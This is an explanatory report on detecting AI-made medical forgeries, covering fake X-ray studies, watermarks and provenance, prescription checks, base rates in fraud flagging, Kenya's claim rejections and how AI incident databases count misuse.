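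These statements are some of the best evidence against a surge, because they come from organisations that would be paying for it, but they are brief. UPMC's spokesperson declined to be named, and neither organisation defined "significant" or described how it looks for AI. An insurer that pays a claim backed by a convincing AI-made record will file it as genuine, and even if it later discovers the fraud, it may not learn how the record was written. Few detected attempts could therefore mean few attempts or poor detection. Highmark's statement is also hard to interpret, because Spear gave no number and an insurer that has bought more detection tools may find more fakes even if fraud has not increased.

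Tips from patients avoid part of this problem. Spear said that some of Highmark's best referrals come from members who receive a letter about care they never had. These members know the claim is false without having to judge whether AI wrote the record. If AI were helping providers bill for many more visits that never happened, such complaints should rise even where the records look perfect. But these complaints would not reveal a patient who had altered his own hospital certificate, as the man in Busan did.

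## Telling false documents and images from genuine ones

The insurers that paid the man in Busan could have caught his altered hospital certificate by examining the picture for flaws, searching the file for traces of the software that produced it, or asking the hospital when he had stayed there. Flaws in the picture might have shown that somebody had changed it, and traces in the file might have shown that ChatGPT had processed it, but only the hospital could confirm the real dates. Most checks on medical documents and images are versions of these three methods.

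### Looking for flaws

Inspection means judging a document or image by its appearance and content. Garbled lettering, a clinic that doesn't exist or a discharge date before the admission date is a good reason to ask questions. Finding no flaws is much less informative, because it rules out only the flaws the inspector knew to look for.

Visual flaws become less useful for spotting fakes as image generators improve. Garbled text, for example, became a less reliable sign once generators could write legibly. Factual errors, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist, stay useful for longer.

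Genuine records have flaws too, such as typing errors, crooked scans and missing dates. A genuine document or image can also support a false claim. For example, somebody could submit a real X-ray of another person's broken wrist, and a search for signs of AI would rightly find none.

### X-rays made with ChatGPT

X-rays are a demanding test of whether people can spot fakes by inspection, because trained specialists read them. In the journal Radiology, Tordjman (2026) reported a 2025 experiment with 17 radiologists in six countries. Their experience ranged from none to 40 years, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

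The 17 radiologists first saw 154 X-rays of various body parts. Half were genuine, and the researchers had made the other half with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked the radiologists to rate each image's quality and give a diagnosis, without telling them what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images.

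After learning that some of the X-rays were fake, the radiologists sorted them into real and AI-generated. They were right 75% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

Half the X-rays were fake, but only 41% of the radiologists remarked on the fakes before being warned about them. Some accounts mistake this figure for an accuracy score. AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, wrote in a press release that the radiologists had at first identified only 41% of the fake X-rays. The study has no accuracy score from before the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. The 41% is still informative because a claims reviewer who isn't expecting a forgery is in much the same position as the unwarned radiologists.

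A further set of 110 chest X-rays contained 55 fakes made with RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers built to generate chest X-rays. The radiologists' average accuracy on this set was 70%, not clearly different from their result for GPT-4o's images. The press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of their scores, but in the paper those numbers are the margin of error around the average, so the best and worst scores may have been further apart.

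The researchers gave the same sorting task to four AI models. On the images from GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). No model caught every fake in either set. Newer models have replaced all four, but the pattern suggests that software may recognise fakes better when they come from a familiar generator.

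The radiologists' accuracy did not depend on their years of experience, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. Tordjman said the fakes often look "too perfect", with very smooth bones, straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that may cross only one side of the bone. These clues will help only until generators can produce less regular images.

Images from newer models seem harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used one model from OpenAI and one from Google to make 1,280 chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They mixed these with 320 genuine X-rays of the same conditions. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, recognised 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of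 the genuine X-rays.

The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fake X-rays that a model had made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those it had made from a description and a healthy person's real X-ray. This is a problem for insurers because a dishonest claimant may well have a genuine X-ray to start from. The radiologists did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same condition. Insurers rarely have such a pair, but a patient's earlier X-rays might help in a similar way.

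The two studies used different readers and images, so the lower detection rate doesn't by itself measure how much generators improved in a year. Wang and colleagues' study also had only four readers, who often disagreed about which images were fake.

### Provenance marks and file data

Most digital files carry data such as their creation date and the program that saved them. These data can expose a careless forger, for example if a hospital letter dated 2023 is in a file created last week. But scanning an old letter also creates a new file, and anyone can change or delete ordinary file data with free software.

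A provenance mark is a signed record or hidden signal in a file that shows how the file was made. OpenAI puts both kinds into the images ChatGPT generates. The signed record, called Content Credentials, can include the tool used and the time of creation, and software can check its digital signature to confirm that it came from OpenAI. The hidden signal is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind that is part of the image itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the watermark for images in May and for audio in July.

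Taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove the signed record. The watermark may survive a screenshot, but heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

If a check finds a mark, an OpenAI tool has probably processed the file. OpenAI warns on a help page that the mark doesn't show how much the tool changed, who used it or whether the content is accurate. If a patient asks ChatGPT to brighten a dark photograph of a genuine prescription, the result could carry the same mark as a complete forgery. The mark is therefore a good reason to call the doctor, but not to reject the prescription.

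A check that finds no mark does not show whether an image is genuine. The image may come from another company's generator or an older model, or it may have lost its marks since it was made. The fake consent recordings in the Medicare cases allegedly supported claims from 2022 and 2023, years before ChatGPT's audio carried a watermark. A forgery made by hand in image-editing software has no AI mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many makers of image generators have little incentive to mark their output. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

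Text is harder to mark than pictures. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has watermarked its text in the European Union by slightly shifting its choice of words according to a secret key. A detector with the key can check whether the pattern appears more often than chance would explain. In OpenAI's tests in the EU's 24 official languages, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake recognised between 42.2% of marked texts (in Romanian) and 69.0% (in Spanish). OpenAI could improve the weaker results by strengthening the watermark. Paraphrasing or translating a text can hide the mark. The EU's code of practice exempts texts of less than about 150 words, including most prescriptions and many clinical notes, because they are too short for reliable detection.

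Insurers also have limited access to these checks. OpenAI offers its text detector only to research institutions and similar bodies. Anyone can check images, audio and PDF files for free up to a limit, but OpenAI's programme for higher limits excludes commercial fraud prevention. An insurer could therefore check a few suspicious files, but probably not every attachment it receives.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), a report by Microsoft researchers, compares signed records, watermarks and fingerprinting. Fingerprinting reduces an image to a short code that changes little when somebody crops or compresses it, so software can search for copies of a known image. *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (Campus Technology, 2026) summarises the report's main conclusion that none of these methods can reliably separate AI-generated material from authentic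 material on its own, and that relying too heavily on one could mislead the public. Fingerprinting could still help Indian pharmacy sites detect a prescription picture reused on several of them, provided they shared their codes, and it wouldn't need to establish whether AI had made the picture.

Marks on genuine items may be more useful than marks on fakes. A forger will want to remove a mark showing that AI made an item, but can't easily add a hospital's valid digital signature. The RSNA release recommends that X-ray machines attach a signature linked to the technologist when the image is taken. The signed German prescriptions that pharmacists can check in a PDF reader work on the same principle. A missing signature would mean little at first, because most genuine X-rays would lack one too, but it would become suspicious once nearly every hospital signed its images.

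### Verifying a prescription

The third kind of check is to ask the supposed source whether the document or image is genuine. This can expose even a perfect forgery, unless the person who answers is the forger or an accomplice.

Australia's NSW Health Professional Councils Authority tells pharmacists in *Fraudulent prescriptions* (2024, updated May 2026) to get the prescriber's contact details from an independent source, never from the prescription, and recommends looking up the prescriber in the national register. It warns that sophisticated forgeries may include false contact details and that some medical centres listed online aren't legitimate. The fake clinic in Berlin would have fooled a pharmacist who ignored either warning.

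An incoming call to the pharmacy does not confirm that a prescription is genuine. The New South Wales regulator lists as a warning sign a supposed prescriber phoning ahead to ask about stock. The pharmacy regulator in Manitoba, Canada, reports that more forgeries now arrive by fax or telephone. Its *Protecting Patients, Preventing Fraud* advises pharmacists to compare the fax number with the one registered for the clinic, and to be wary of callers who can't give identifying details about the clinic or the prescriber.

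Pharmacists can also check official records, but these are often weaker evidence than they seem. In Australia, the Victorian Department of Health's *Fraudulent prescription alerts* describes how pharmacists have been misled by SafeScript, the state's database of high-risk medicines, and by PBS Online, the system through which pharmacies claim payment for subsidised medicines.

| What the pharmacist finds | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
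|---|---|---|
| An earlier supply of the same medicine in SafeScript | A pharmacy dispensed it | The earlier prescription may also have been forged |
| A doctor's matching order in SafeScript | Somebody probably issued that prescription from the doctor's system | The paper at the counter may be a scanned copy |
| No doctor's order in SafeScript | Very little | Many clinics don't send their orders to the database, and handwritten ones never appear |
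| Approval by PBS Online | The payment system accepted the claim | The doctor may never have written the prescription |

The department also warns that comparing a prescription's handwriting with that of one already in the pharmacy's files is little help if the same person forged both. Some pharmacies therefore keep copies that prescribers have confirmed. Pharmacists should also record every call to a prescriber, including failed attempts, so that a colleague doesn't assume someone has already checked.

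For the most tightly controlled medicines, such as strong opioids, Victoria requires a pharmacist who supplies more than two days' worth to either recognise the prescriber's handwriting or have taken all reasonable steps to verify the prescription. In New South Wales, a pharmacist must verify prescriptions for these medicines if both the patient and the prescriber are unfamiliar. If the prescriber can't be reached and nothing seems wrong, the pharmacist may supply up to two days' worth where this is clinically appropriate. This is a sensible compromise because it limits what a forger can gain while still allowing a patient in severe pain to get some medicine.

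With electronic prescriptions, a forger has no document to alter or imitate, but the system verifies the account, not the person using it. A criminal with a doctor's login can send a false order that passes every technical check. That order may then appear in the prescription database too, so a pharmacist who compares the two would not detect the fraud.

Calling the doctor on an independently obtained number still works when a prescription has been issued with a stolen login, because the doctor won't recognise the order. But pharmacists can't call about every electronic prescription, so they need a reason to check a particular one, such as an unusually large quantity or a prescriber far from the patient's home. The New South Wales guidance lists the same warning signs for electronic prescriptions as for paper ones. Only the clinic and its software supplier can prevent the login from being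 stolen.

### Why most flagged claims can be genuine

Calls take time, so an insurer with many thousands of claims may use software to choose which ones to investigate. Even accurate software can flag far more genuine claims than fake ones, because genuine claims are so much more common.

Three numbers determine how far an insurer can trust a flag. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of fakes that the check flags. The specificity, *c*, is the share of genuine items that it correctly passes. The third number, *p*, is the share of all items that are fake. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that really are fake:

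positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are fake and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all items that are genuine but flagged by mistake (false positives).

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 500 are fake, so *p* is 0.5%. Its software catches 90% of the fakes and passes 95% of the genuine claims. It therefore flags 450 fakes and 5% of the 99,500 genuine claims, which is 4,975. Only about 8% of the 5,425 flagged claims are fake. The table shows the results of other checks on the same claims, including one as accurate as Wang and colleagues' radiologists.

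| Check | Fakes flagged (of 500) | Genuine claims flagged (of 99,500) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 90%, *c* = 95% | 450 | 4,975 | About 8% |
| *s* = 100%, *c* = 95% | 500 | 4,975 | About 9% |
| *s* = 90%, *c* = 99.5% | 450 | About 498 | About 47% |
| *s* = 45%, *c* = 92.4% (the radiologists) | 225 | About 7,560 | About 3% |

Catching every fake barely increases the share of flagged claims that are actually fake, whereas cutting the error rate on genuine claims from 5% to 0.5% raises that share to almost half. Buyers of detection software should therefore ask first how often it flags genuine documents.

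The last row also shows why results from an experiment don't carry over to an insurer's office. In Wang and colleagues' study, 96% of the images that radiologists flagged as fake were fake, because four out of five images in the study were fake. If only one image in 200 were fake, about 3% of the images that equally skilled radiologists flagged would be fake.

A second check can make the flags much more reliable. If the insurer put the 5,425 flagged claims through another check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 405 fake and 249 genuine claims would remain flagged, so 62% of the flags would be right. However, the two checks together would miss 95 of the 500 fakes. This calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that both flag blurry scans would tend to flag the same genuine claims, so a call to the hospital is a better second check than another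 program.

Nobody knows *p*, because undetected fakes aren't counted. An insurer can still measure its system's positive predictive value by fully investigating a random sample of the claims the system flags. To estimate how many fakes the system misses, the insurer would also have to investigate a sample of the claims it passes.

### Detection software

Companies now sell software meant to detect AI-made medical records and images, but a product that scores well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use. AI or Not announced that its product had caught 100% of the fake X-rays in a test with images from the Radiology study, with an overall accuracy of 95%. If it missed no fakes, all its errors were genuine X-rays flagged as fake, and if half of the images were genuine, as in the study, it flagged about 10% of the genuine ones. At those rates, among the 100,000 claims in the example,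 it would flag all 500 fakes and 9,950 genuine claims, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

Outside researchers produced the images for the test, which AI or Not called independent, but the company announced the result in its own press release. The images come from generators that are now old. The researchers have also published a set of them with a quiz, so a developer could adjust its product to them. There is no sign that AI or Not did this, but a fair test needs images the developer has never seen.

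Codoxo, another company, sells a product called Deepfake Detection to American health insurers. Help Net Security's *Codoxo’s Deepfake Detection identifies AI-generated medical records for health plans* reports the launch and quotes Kurt Spear of Highmark, who agrees that insurers need new ways to find fabricated documents. His support shows demand for the product, but the article gives no accuracy figures to show whether it works.

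One of Codoxo's features looks for the same record under several patients' names, and another compares documents with the provider's billing history. Neither depends on recognising AI. They may well be the most useful features, because they look for signs of fraud itself. Signs of AI are a weaker clue in medical notes, since many honest doctors now use AI to draft theirs. A detector that correctly identified every AI-written note would flag all of these doctors but miss a clinic that typed its false notes by hand.

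The Radiology study independently tested general-purpose AI models, not products designed for detection. Other researchers could use its published images to compare several of those products. A more useful test for insurers would include poor scans, AI-drafted notes from real visits and fakes from recent generators, with errors on genuine documents reported separately.

### Rejected hospital claims in Kenya

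A false positive does little harm if a reviewer clears it in five minutes, but hospitals in Kenya say that errors by an automated system have cost them entire payments. Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority (SHA), checks claims with a system that the government describes as AI-driven. *Duale* (Otieno, 2026) reports that by late February the SHA had rejected claims worth 12.7 billion shillings (roughly $100 million). The health minister, Aden Duale, called these claims fraudulent and the sum "money saved, not lost". The government had sent 1,188 files to criminal investigators, and prosecutors had charged 26 suspects.

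Simon Kigondu, president of the Kenya Medical Association, disputes that description. HapaKenya's *How clerical errors being mislabelled by SHA as fraud are undermining healthcare* (2026) is based on his account of a woman who spent four days at Kigumo Sub-County Hospital for a planned caesarean, which the insurer had approved in advance. The hospital sent a birth notification, a discharge summary and an invoice. The system rejected the claim because the invoice had no dates, so the hospital received nothing. Kigondu says that hospitals had no way to correct such a claim and that SHA passed rejections to the health ministry as suspected fraud.

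If his account is accurate, the system correctly flagged the missing dates, and the false positive arose when somebody treated a clerical omission as a sign of fraud. The case shows what can happen to a genuine claim after a machine flags it, but it does not involve a forged or AI-made document, and a simple rule could have found the omission without AI.

Kigondu also reports that the hospital analysed claims worth 10 million shillings and found that it had lost 8.8% of the money to clerical errors alone. This is one hospital's own analysis, and Kigondu speaks for doctors who want to be paid. Duale has an interest in showing that the new system saves money, and a rejected claim does not prove fraud. Investigators could settle much of the dispute by examining a random sample of the rejected claims and asking the patients whether they received the care.

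Later figures from SHA support part of Kigondu's complaint. *SHA rejects one in five claims from hospitals* (Muchangi, 2026) reports that county health facilities had submitted claims worth 40.91 billion shillings by the end of June. More than 8 billion shillings' worth had been rejected, sent back for correction or held up for missing documents. The headline is misleading because SHA may still pay many of these claims. In earlier SHA reports, incomplete paperwork was the most common reason for rejection.

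Some providers have admitted making fraudulent claims, and SHA has recovered almost 300 million shillings, according to an August report by Kahenda (2026), *SHA recovers Sh300m in fraud claims as 15 cases go to court*. This sum can't be compared directly with the 12.7 billion in rejected claims, because SHA never paid those claims and can recover only money it has paid.

Hospitals also suffer financially, though rejected claims explain only part of the damage. An earlier article, *SHA woes* (Kahenda, 2026), describes a private hospital near Nairobi that closed its maternity wing and laid off at least seven nurses. SHA had rejected 2.2 million shillings of its claims, some of them after approving the treatment. But SHA also owed the hospital 17 million shillings, and the previous public insurer had left 29 million unpaid. Late payment probably did more harm there than false positives. The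 owner of another hospital, in Mombasa, complained that SHA rejected claims without explaining why, which makes it hard for an honest hospital to avoid repeating a mistake.

Kenya's experience is a warning for proposals to make insurers more suspicious. Amador Medina and colleagues want American insurers to verify the identity of patients and providers, look for unusual patterns before paying, and assume that each claim is fraudulent until it is proven valid. This could stop many false claims that insurers now pay first and try to recover later. It would also make honest providers responsible for every gap in their paperwork, so the effect would depend on what an insurer does when a claim fails a check.

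Kigondu has proposed giving hospitals 30 to 60 days to correct clerical errors, requiring a clinical audit before anyone alleges fraud, and creating an independent tribunal for appeals. SHA's July statement described a category of returned claims that hospitals can correct, so at least some claims now have the first of these protections. Under a rule allowing corrections, the hospital in Kigumo could have added the dates to its invoice and been paid for the caesarean.

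## How cases are found and counted

The AI Incident Database lists Kenya's rejected hospital claims as Incident 1771. The incident's title describes legitimate claims that an AI system reportedly rejected as fraudulent, while the health minister counts the rejections as fraud prevented. Other figures for misuse also depend on who noticed the cases, how much they could see and how they chose to record them.

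### Who notices misuse

| Who notices | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and impersonated doctors | A bill for a visit that never happened, goods that never came, their own face in an advertisement | Deceptions that work, because a patient who still trusts the doctor in a video has nothing to report |
| Journalists and fact-checkers | Public videos, advertisements and websites | Private chatbot conversations and documents in insurers' files |
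| Researchers who test chatbots | How a system responds to a known request | Whether any fraudster has made such a request |
| Regulators | Sellers and products under their rules | How a seller made the material, if the law doesn't require them to find out |
| Prosecutors | Bank records, messages and confessions | Small cases and suspects abroad |
| Insurers | Claims, and records they ask for | Forgeries they believed and paid for |
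| AI companies | Their own customers' accounts and requests | What customers did with the results, and anything made with another company's model |

Prosecutors usually have the best evidence, but they are slow. In Minnesota, the first guilty pleas over client notes written by ChatGPT came four years after that fraud began.

AI companies are the only ones in the table that can see a customer ask for a fake testimonial, but outsiders learn only what the companies publish. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethical incidents, found a lack of incident reporting by AI developers. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. An advertisement with an invented doctor would probably not qualify. Companies sometimes volunteer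 information. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant. But a company's silence about health scams is only weak evidence that its customers aren't running any.

In Brazil, journalists' reporting led to further discoveries. *A indústria global de falsos médicos feitos por IA* (Toledo, 2026), published by BBC News Brasil on 1 July 2026, investigated a market in videos, e-books and courses that use alarming health claims to hold older viewers' attention. Hélio Brasileiro, a doctor, saw the BBC's reporting and filed a police complaint against YouTube channels that had used his image (Toledo, *O médico que teve imagem clonada por IA para vender curas milagrosas*, 2026). In September, a federal task force and the attorney general's office identified 97 YouTube profiles with AI-made doctors and asked Google to act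 (IstoÉ, *AGU notifica Google por perfis de IA com desinformação na saúde*, 2026). By 1 October, Google had removed 46 channels (Monteiro de Barros, *Google remove 46 canais do YouTube que usavam IA para criar médicos*, 2026).

Specialist doctors in the state of Espírito Santo also described late diagnoses and patients who had stopped taking medicines, according to *Falsos médicos criados com IA põem saúde de idosos em risco* (Spinassé, 2026). These accounts are better evidence of harm than a video's view count, but they miss people who don't see a doctor and patients who don't mention a video.

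The Brazilian government's 97 profiles are far fewer than the channels listed in *1,046 AI-generated ‘medical’ channels*, which the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es published in July 2026. The two figures are compatible, since the fact-checkers probably searched more widely than the government did. Their list includes characters with English and Spanish names. More than 77% of the channels they found had appeared on YouTube since January 2025. The oldest account dates from 2006, long before AI could make such videos, so an account's age doesn't show when its owner began using AI.

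Complaints from ordinary viewers may achieve little. For *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026), Maldita.es reported 20 videos, one from each of 20 channels that promised to cure cancer. All the videos were still online 72 hours later.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports. People submit them, editors review them, and all reports about one event go into a single numbered incident. In October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). Grouping the reports keeps a widely covered scam from being counted many times, but scams that no journalist covered can still be missed.

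The number of new entries also depends on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 incidents the database added from February to April 2026. The largest group was scams and consumer fraud using AI-made media, with 22 incidents. Ten of those 22 concern health, including fake endorsements of weight-loss patches, blood pressure products and eye drops that supposedly reverse short-sightedness.

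Six of those ten took place in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024. They entered the database in 2026 because Atherton, one of its editors, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for missed cases. A plot of the incidents by date of entry would therefore show a rise in health scams in spring 2026 that was caused by the search, not by an increase in scams.

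Atherton's descriptions are full of words such as "purportedly" and "reportedly" because the editors work from news articles, which often don't establish that AI made a video, let alone which AI. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told him that when a scam runs on Facebook, the news reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used.

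### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that depends on software at almost every step. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI. A small language model filters out the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into "incidents", in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm such as an injury or a violation of rights, and "hazards", in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm.

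The models then classify each article, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another model uses up to three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and fill in details such as the type of harm. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with the new one. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the articles. The methodology lists GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so the OECD may have replaced them.

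The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become a separate incident, so a fraud that stays in the news for months may be counted more than once. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On 4 December 2026, OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's front page, had two entries about the fall in Bitcoin's price in which it was attributed to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography.

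The monitor's front page gives a total of about 19,660 incidents and hazards. People who quote the totals can easily miss that some of the hazards are only warnings, such as Bill Gates telling the US Congress about risks to jobs and cybersecurity. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, a study of doctors' views, cites the monitor for the claim that 6,926 AI-related risk incidents "occurred globally in 2024", 360 of them in health care. The monitor's software found and labelled those incidents from that year's news, so the figures are not an estimate of how many occurred.

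Other entries record experiments. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) summarises a study in which the chatbot failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases. OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026) covers a test by the Washington Post. The monitor's entries on the false cancer articles of 2023 and on bixonimania also record experiments. These tests revealed real weaknesses, but none was a crime, so anyone using the monitor to count health frauds would have to exclude them.

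### The Brazil entry of June 2026

A month before the BBC's investigation, the monitor added an entry about Brazil, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Doctors Spread Harmful Health Misinformation Online*. It classifies the case as an incident and lists the type of harm as physical injury. Judging by the date and subject, the entry probably draws on a news report that also appeared on 6 June as NovoEste's *Perfis criam médicos falsos e lucram com desinformação nas redes* (2026). It combines facts that reporters could check with conclusions generated by a language model.

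| Claim in the entry | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| AI-made doctors promoted unproven remedies | Reporters found the videos, including one that recommended potato juice for gastritis and another that promised to cure cataracts with garlic, lemon and honey |
| The advice was false | Doctors who examined the videos for the reporters called the information misleading |
| The characters reached millions | The potato video had 2.2 million views before TikTok removed it, and the cataract video had more than 1.2 million |
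| Older viewers changed or abandoned treatment | Comments from users |
| The videos caused physical injury | The language model's inference from those comments |

The evidence for the first two claims is good. The view counts are probably accurate too, though they don't show how many people believed the videos.

The comments are much weaker evidence. A comment saying that someone gave up their eye drops because of a video may well be true, but it could also be a joke, or invented by the channel's owner to make the remedy look popular. Even a sincere comment doesn't establish the writer's age or show that stopping the treatment did any damage. The model nevertheless described the harm as "realized, not just potential". The entry's summary, also AI-written, is more cautious and mentions only "significant risks to public health".

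The monitor later added at least two more entries. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Impersonate Doctor, Spread Harmful Medical Misinformation to Elderly* (2026) covers Brasileiro's complaint, and OECD's *Brazilian Government Acts Against AI-Generated Fake Medical Content on YouTube* (2026) covers the government's request to YouTube. The police complaint and the government notice are separate events, but they concern the same wave of videos, so a researcher who counted every entry would get three incidents from what may be one problem. The total also wouldn't measure the size of that problem, since the September entry covers 97 profiles and the July entry covers one doctor.

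### Two studies of recorded incidents

The broadest study of health-related incidents is *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, by Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026). They searched 15 public collections and found 488 records about health, which came to 295 incidents from 2012 to 2025 after they removed duplicates. Counting every record as a separate incident would have overstated the total by about two-thirds.

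A summary of the study on the website of the consultancy OwnYourAI lists 120 diagnostic and clinical errors, 92 cases of bias or discrimination, and 77 cases involving privacy, data security or surveillance. It gives no share for deliberate misuse, and none of these three categories corresponds to it. A privacy case, for example, might involve either theft or a hospital's carelessness. *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found 82 health-related incidents in a single collection and rated 14 as high severity and one as critical. It was also mainly about systems that performed badly.

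The summary also contrasts the 295 incidents with about 4.4 million reports in the FDA's database of medical device problems, and suggests that AI incidents are badly underreported. They probably are, but the comparison can't show by how much, because the FDA's database covers all medical devices, most of which don't involve AI, and manufacturers are legally required to report to it.

Deliberate misuse is much more prominent in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which covers 499 incidents involving generative AI in all fields. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, AIAAIC, but left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers recorded who was harmed in each incident, the type of harm and what contributed to it. Malicious use contributed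 to 198 incidents (about 40%), more than any other cause, and hallucination contributed to 56.

Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system themselves. Health care frauds fit this pattern. The patient who buys capsules from an invented doctor and the insurer that pays for a made-up hospital stay never used the image generator, so the company behind it is unlikely to hear from them. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to people who did use the system, as patients do when they ask a chatbot for advice.

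An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, since deepfakes make up so many of the recent cases, but the earlier study also used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the classification method.

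News reports often did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, and in those cases Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. They also warn that their incidents are probably not representative. Sensational subjects that the public understands easily, such as deepfake impersonation, may be overreported, while people who use AI improperly at work have reason to hide it, as would a clinic that uses a chatbot to write false visit notes. The 40% could therefore be too high or too low.

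### Why counts are not rates

Booth reports that incidents of malicious use in the AI Incident Database have risen eightfold since 2022. It is tempting to conclude that AI has become eight times as dangerous in the hands of criminals. But according to Abraham and colleagues, a count of this kind mixes three things: how much people use the technology, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely a harmful event is to reach the database. In simplified form:

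recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per unit of use × share of events recorded

If use, risk per use and reporting each doubled, the count would rise eightfold, although the risk per use had only doubled. The count would rise just as much if use quadrupled and reporting doubled, with no change in risk. Nobody knows how many people use AI to write supplement advertisements or hospital letters, honestly or not, so the count alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

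Press attention affects the share of events that get recorded. Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. The database can also influence the press. In early 2026, its blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale, attributing this to a "study".

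Measuring incidents as a share of AI news doesn't show whether they are becoming more common. According to the OECD's front page, incidents and hazards seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall even as incidents became more common, if newspapers were printing even more about chip exports and new models. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how coverage shifts between them, because coverage depends on what editors consider news.

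Case counts also depend on language and geography. Of the 295 health incidents that Denecke and colleagues studied, 243 involved the United States. American hospitals and insurers may use more AI than most, but American cases are also reported in English, which makes them easiest for compilers to find and read. The Balkan cases show how much a few months of searching in other languages can add.

Uncertainty about whether AI was used can make the count too high or too low. Only a news site's description connects the forgery in the fake Berlin clinic case with AI, so a cautious editor might leave the case out, while another would include it. If a pharmacist recognises a forged prescription because the doctor it names has retired, nobody may ever ask how the forger made it, and any use of AI would go uncounted.

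### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Abraham and colleagues propose treating incident data the way public health agencies treat reports of an infectious disease. Those agencies rarely know the true number of infections, because many patients are never tested and reports arrive late. They still have to decide what to do, so they judge which phase an outbreak has reached. The proposal defines six phases for a type of AI harm:

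1. No evidenced occurrence.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, in which incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated.
6. Rare and mitigated.

The response would depend on the phase, ranging from monitoring for early warnings to mandatory reporting and audits. To decide which phase a type of harm is in, analysts would first correct the case counts for late reports, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. A panel of experts would then interpret the result.

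The team tested the statistical part on self-driving cars, where a better record exists. Companies testing these cars in California must report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles their cars have driven. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly with the official collision counts (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, although California recorded at least one collision every month. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

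This is strong evidence against reading trends directly from news-based counts. It may not apply to fraud in the same way, since many collisions are too minor for newspapers to cover. But a forged sick note is about as unlikely to make the news as a minor collision, and the forger wants to keep it hidden.

The researchers also applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, for which no official record exists. They found a lasting shift to a higher level in March 2022, which persisted when they varied their assumptions. Under their six-phase rules, the problem was "endemic and mitigated", but they judged it "endemic and unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way.

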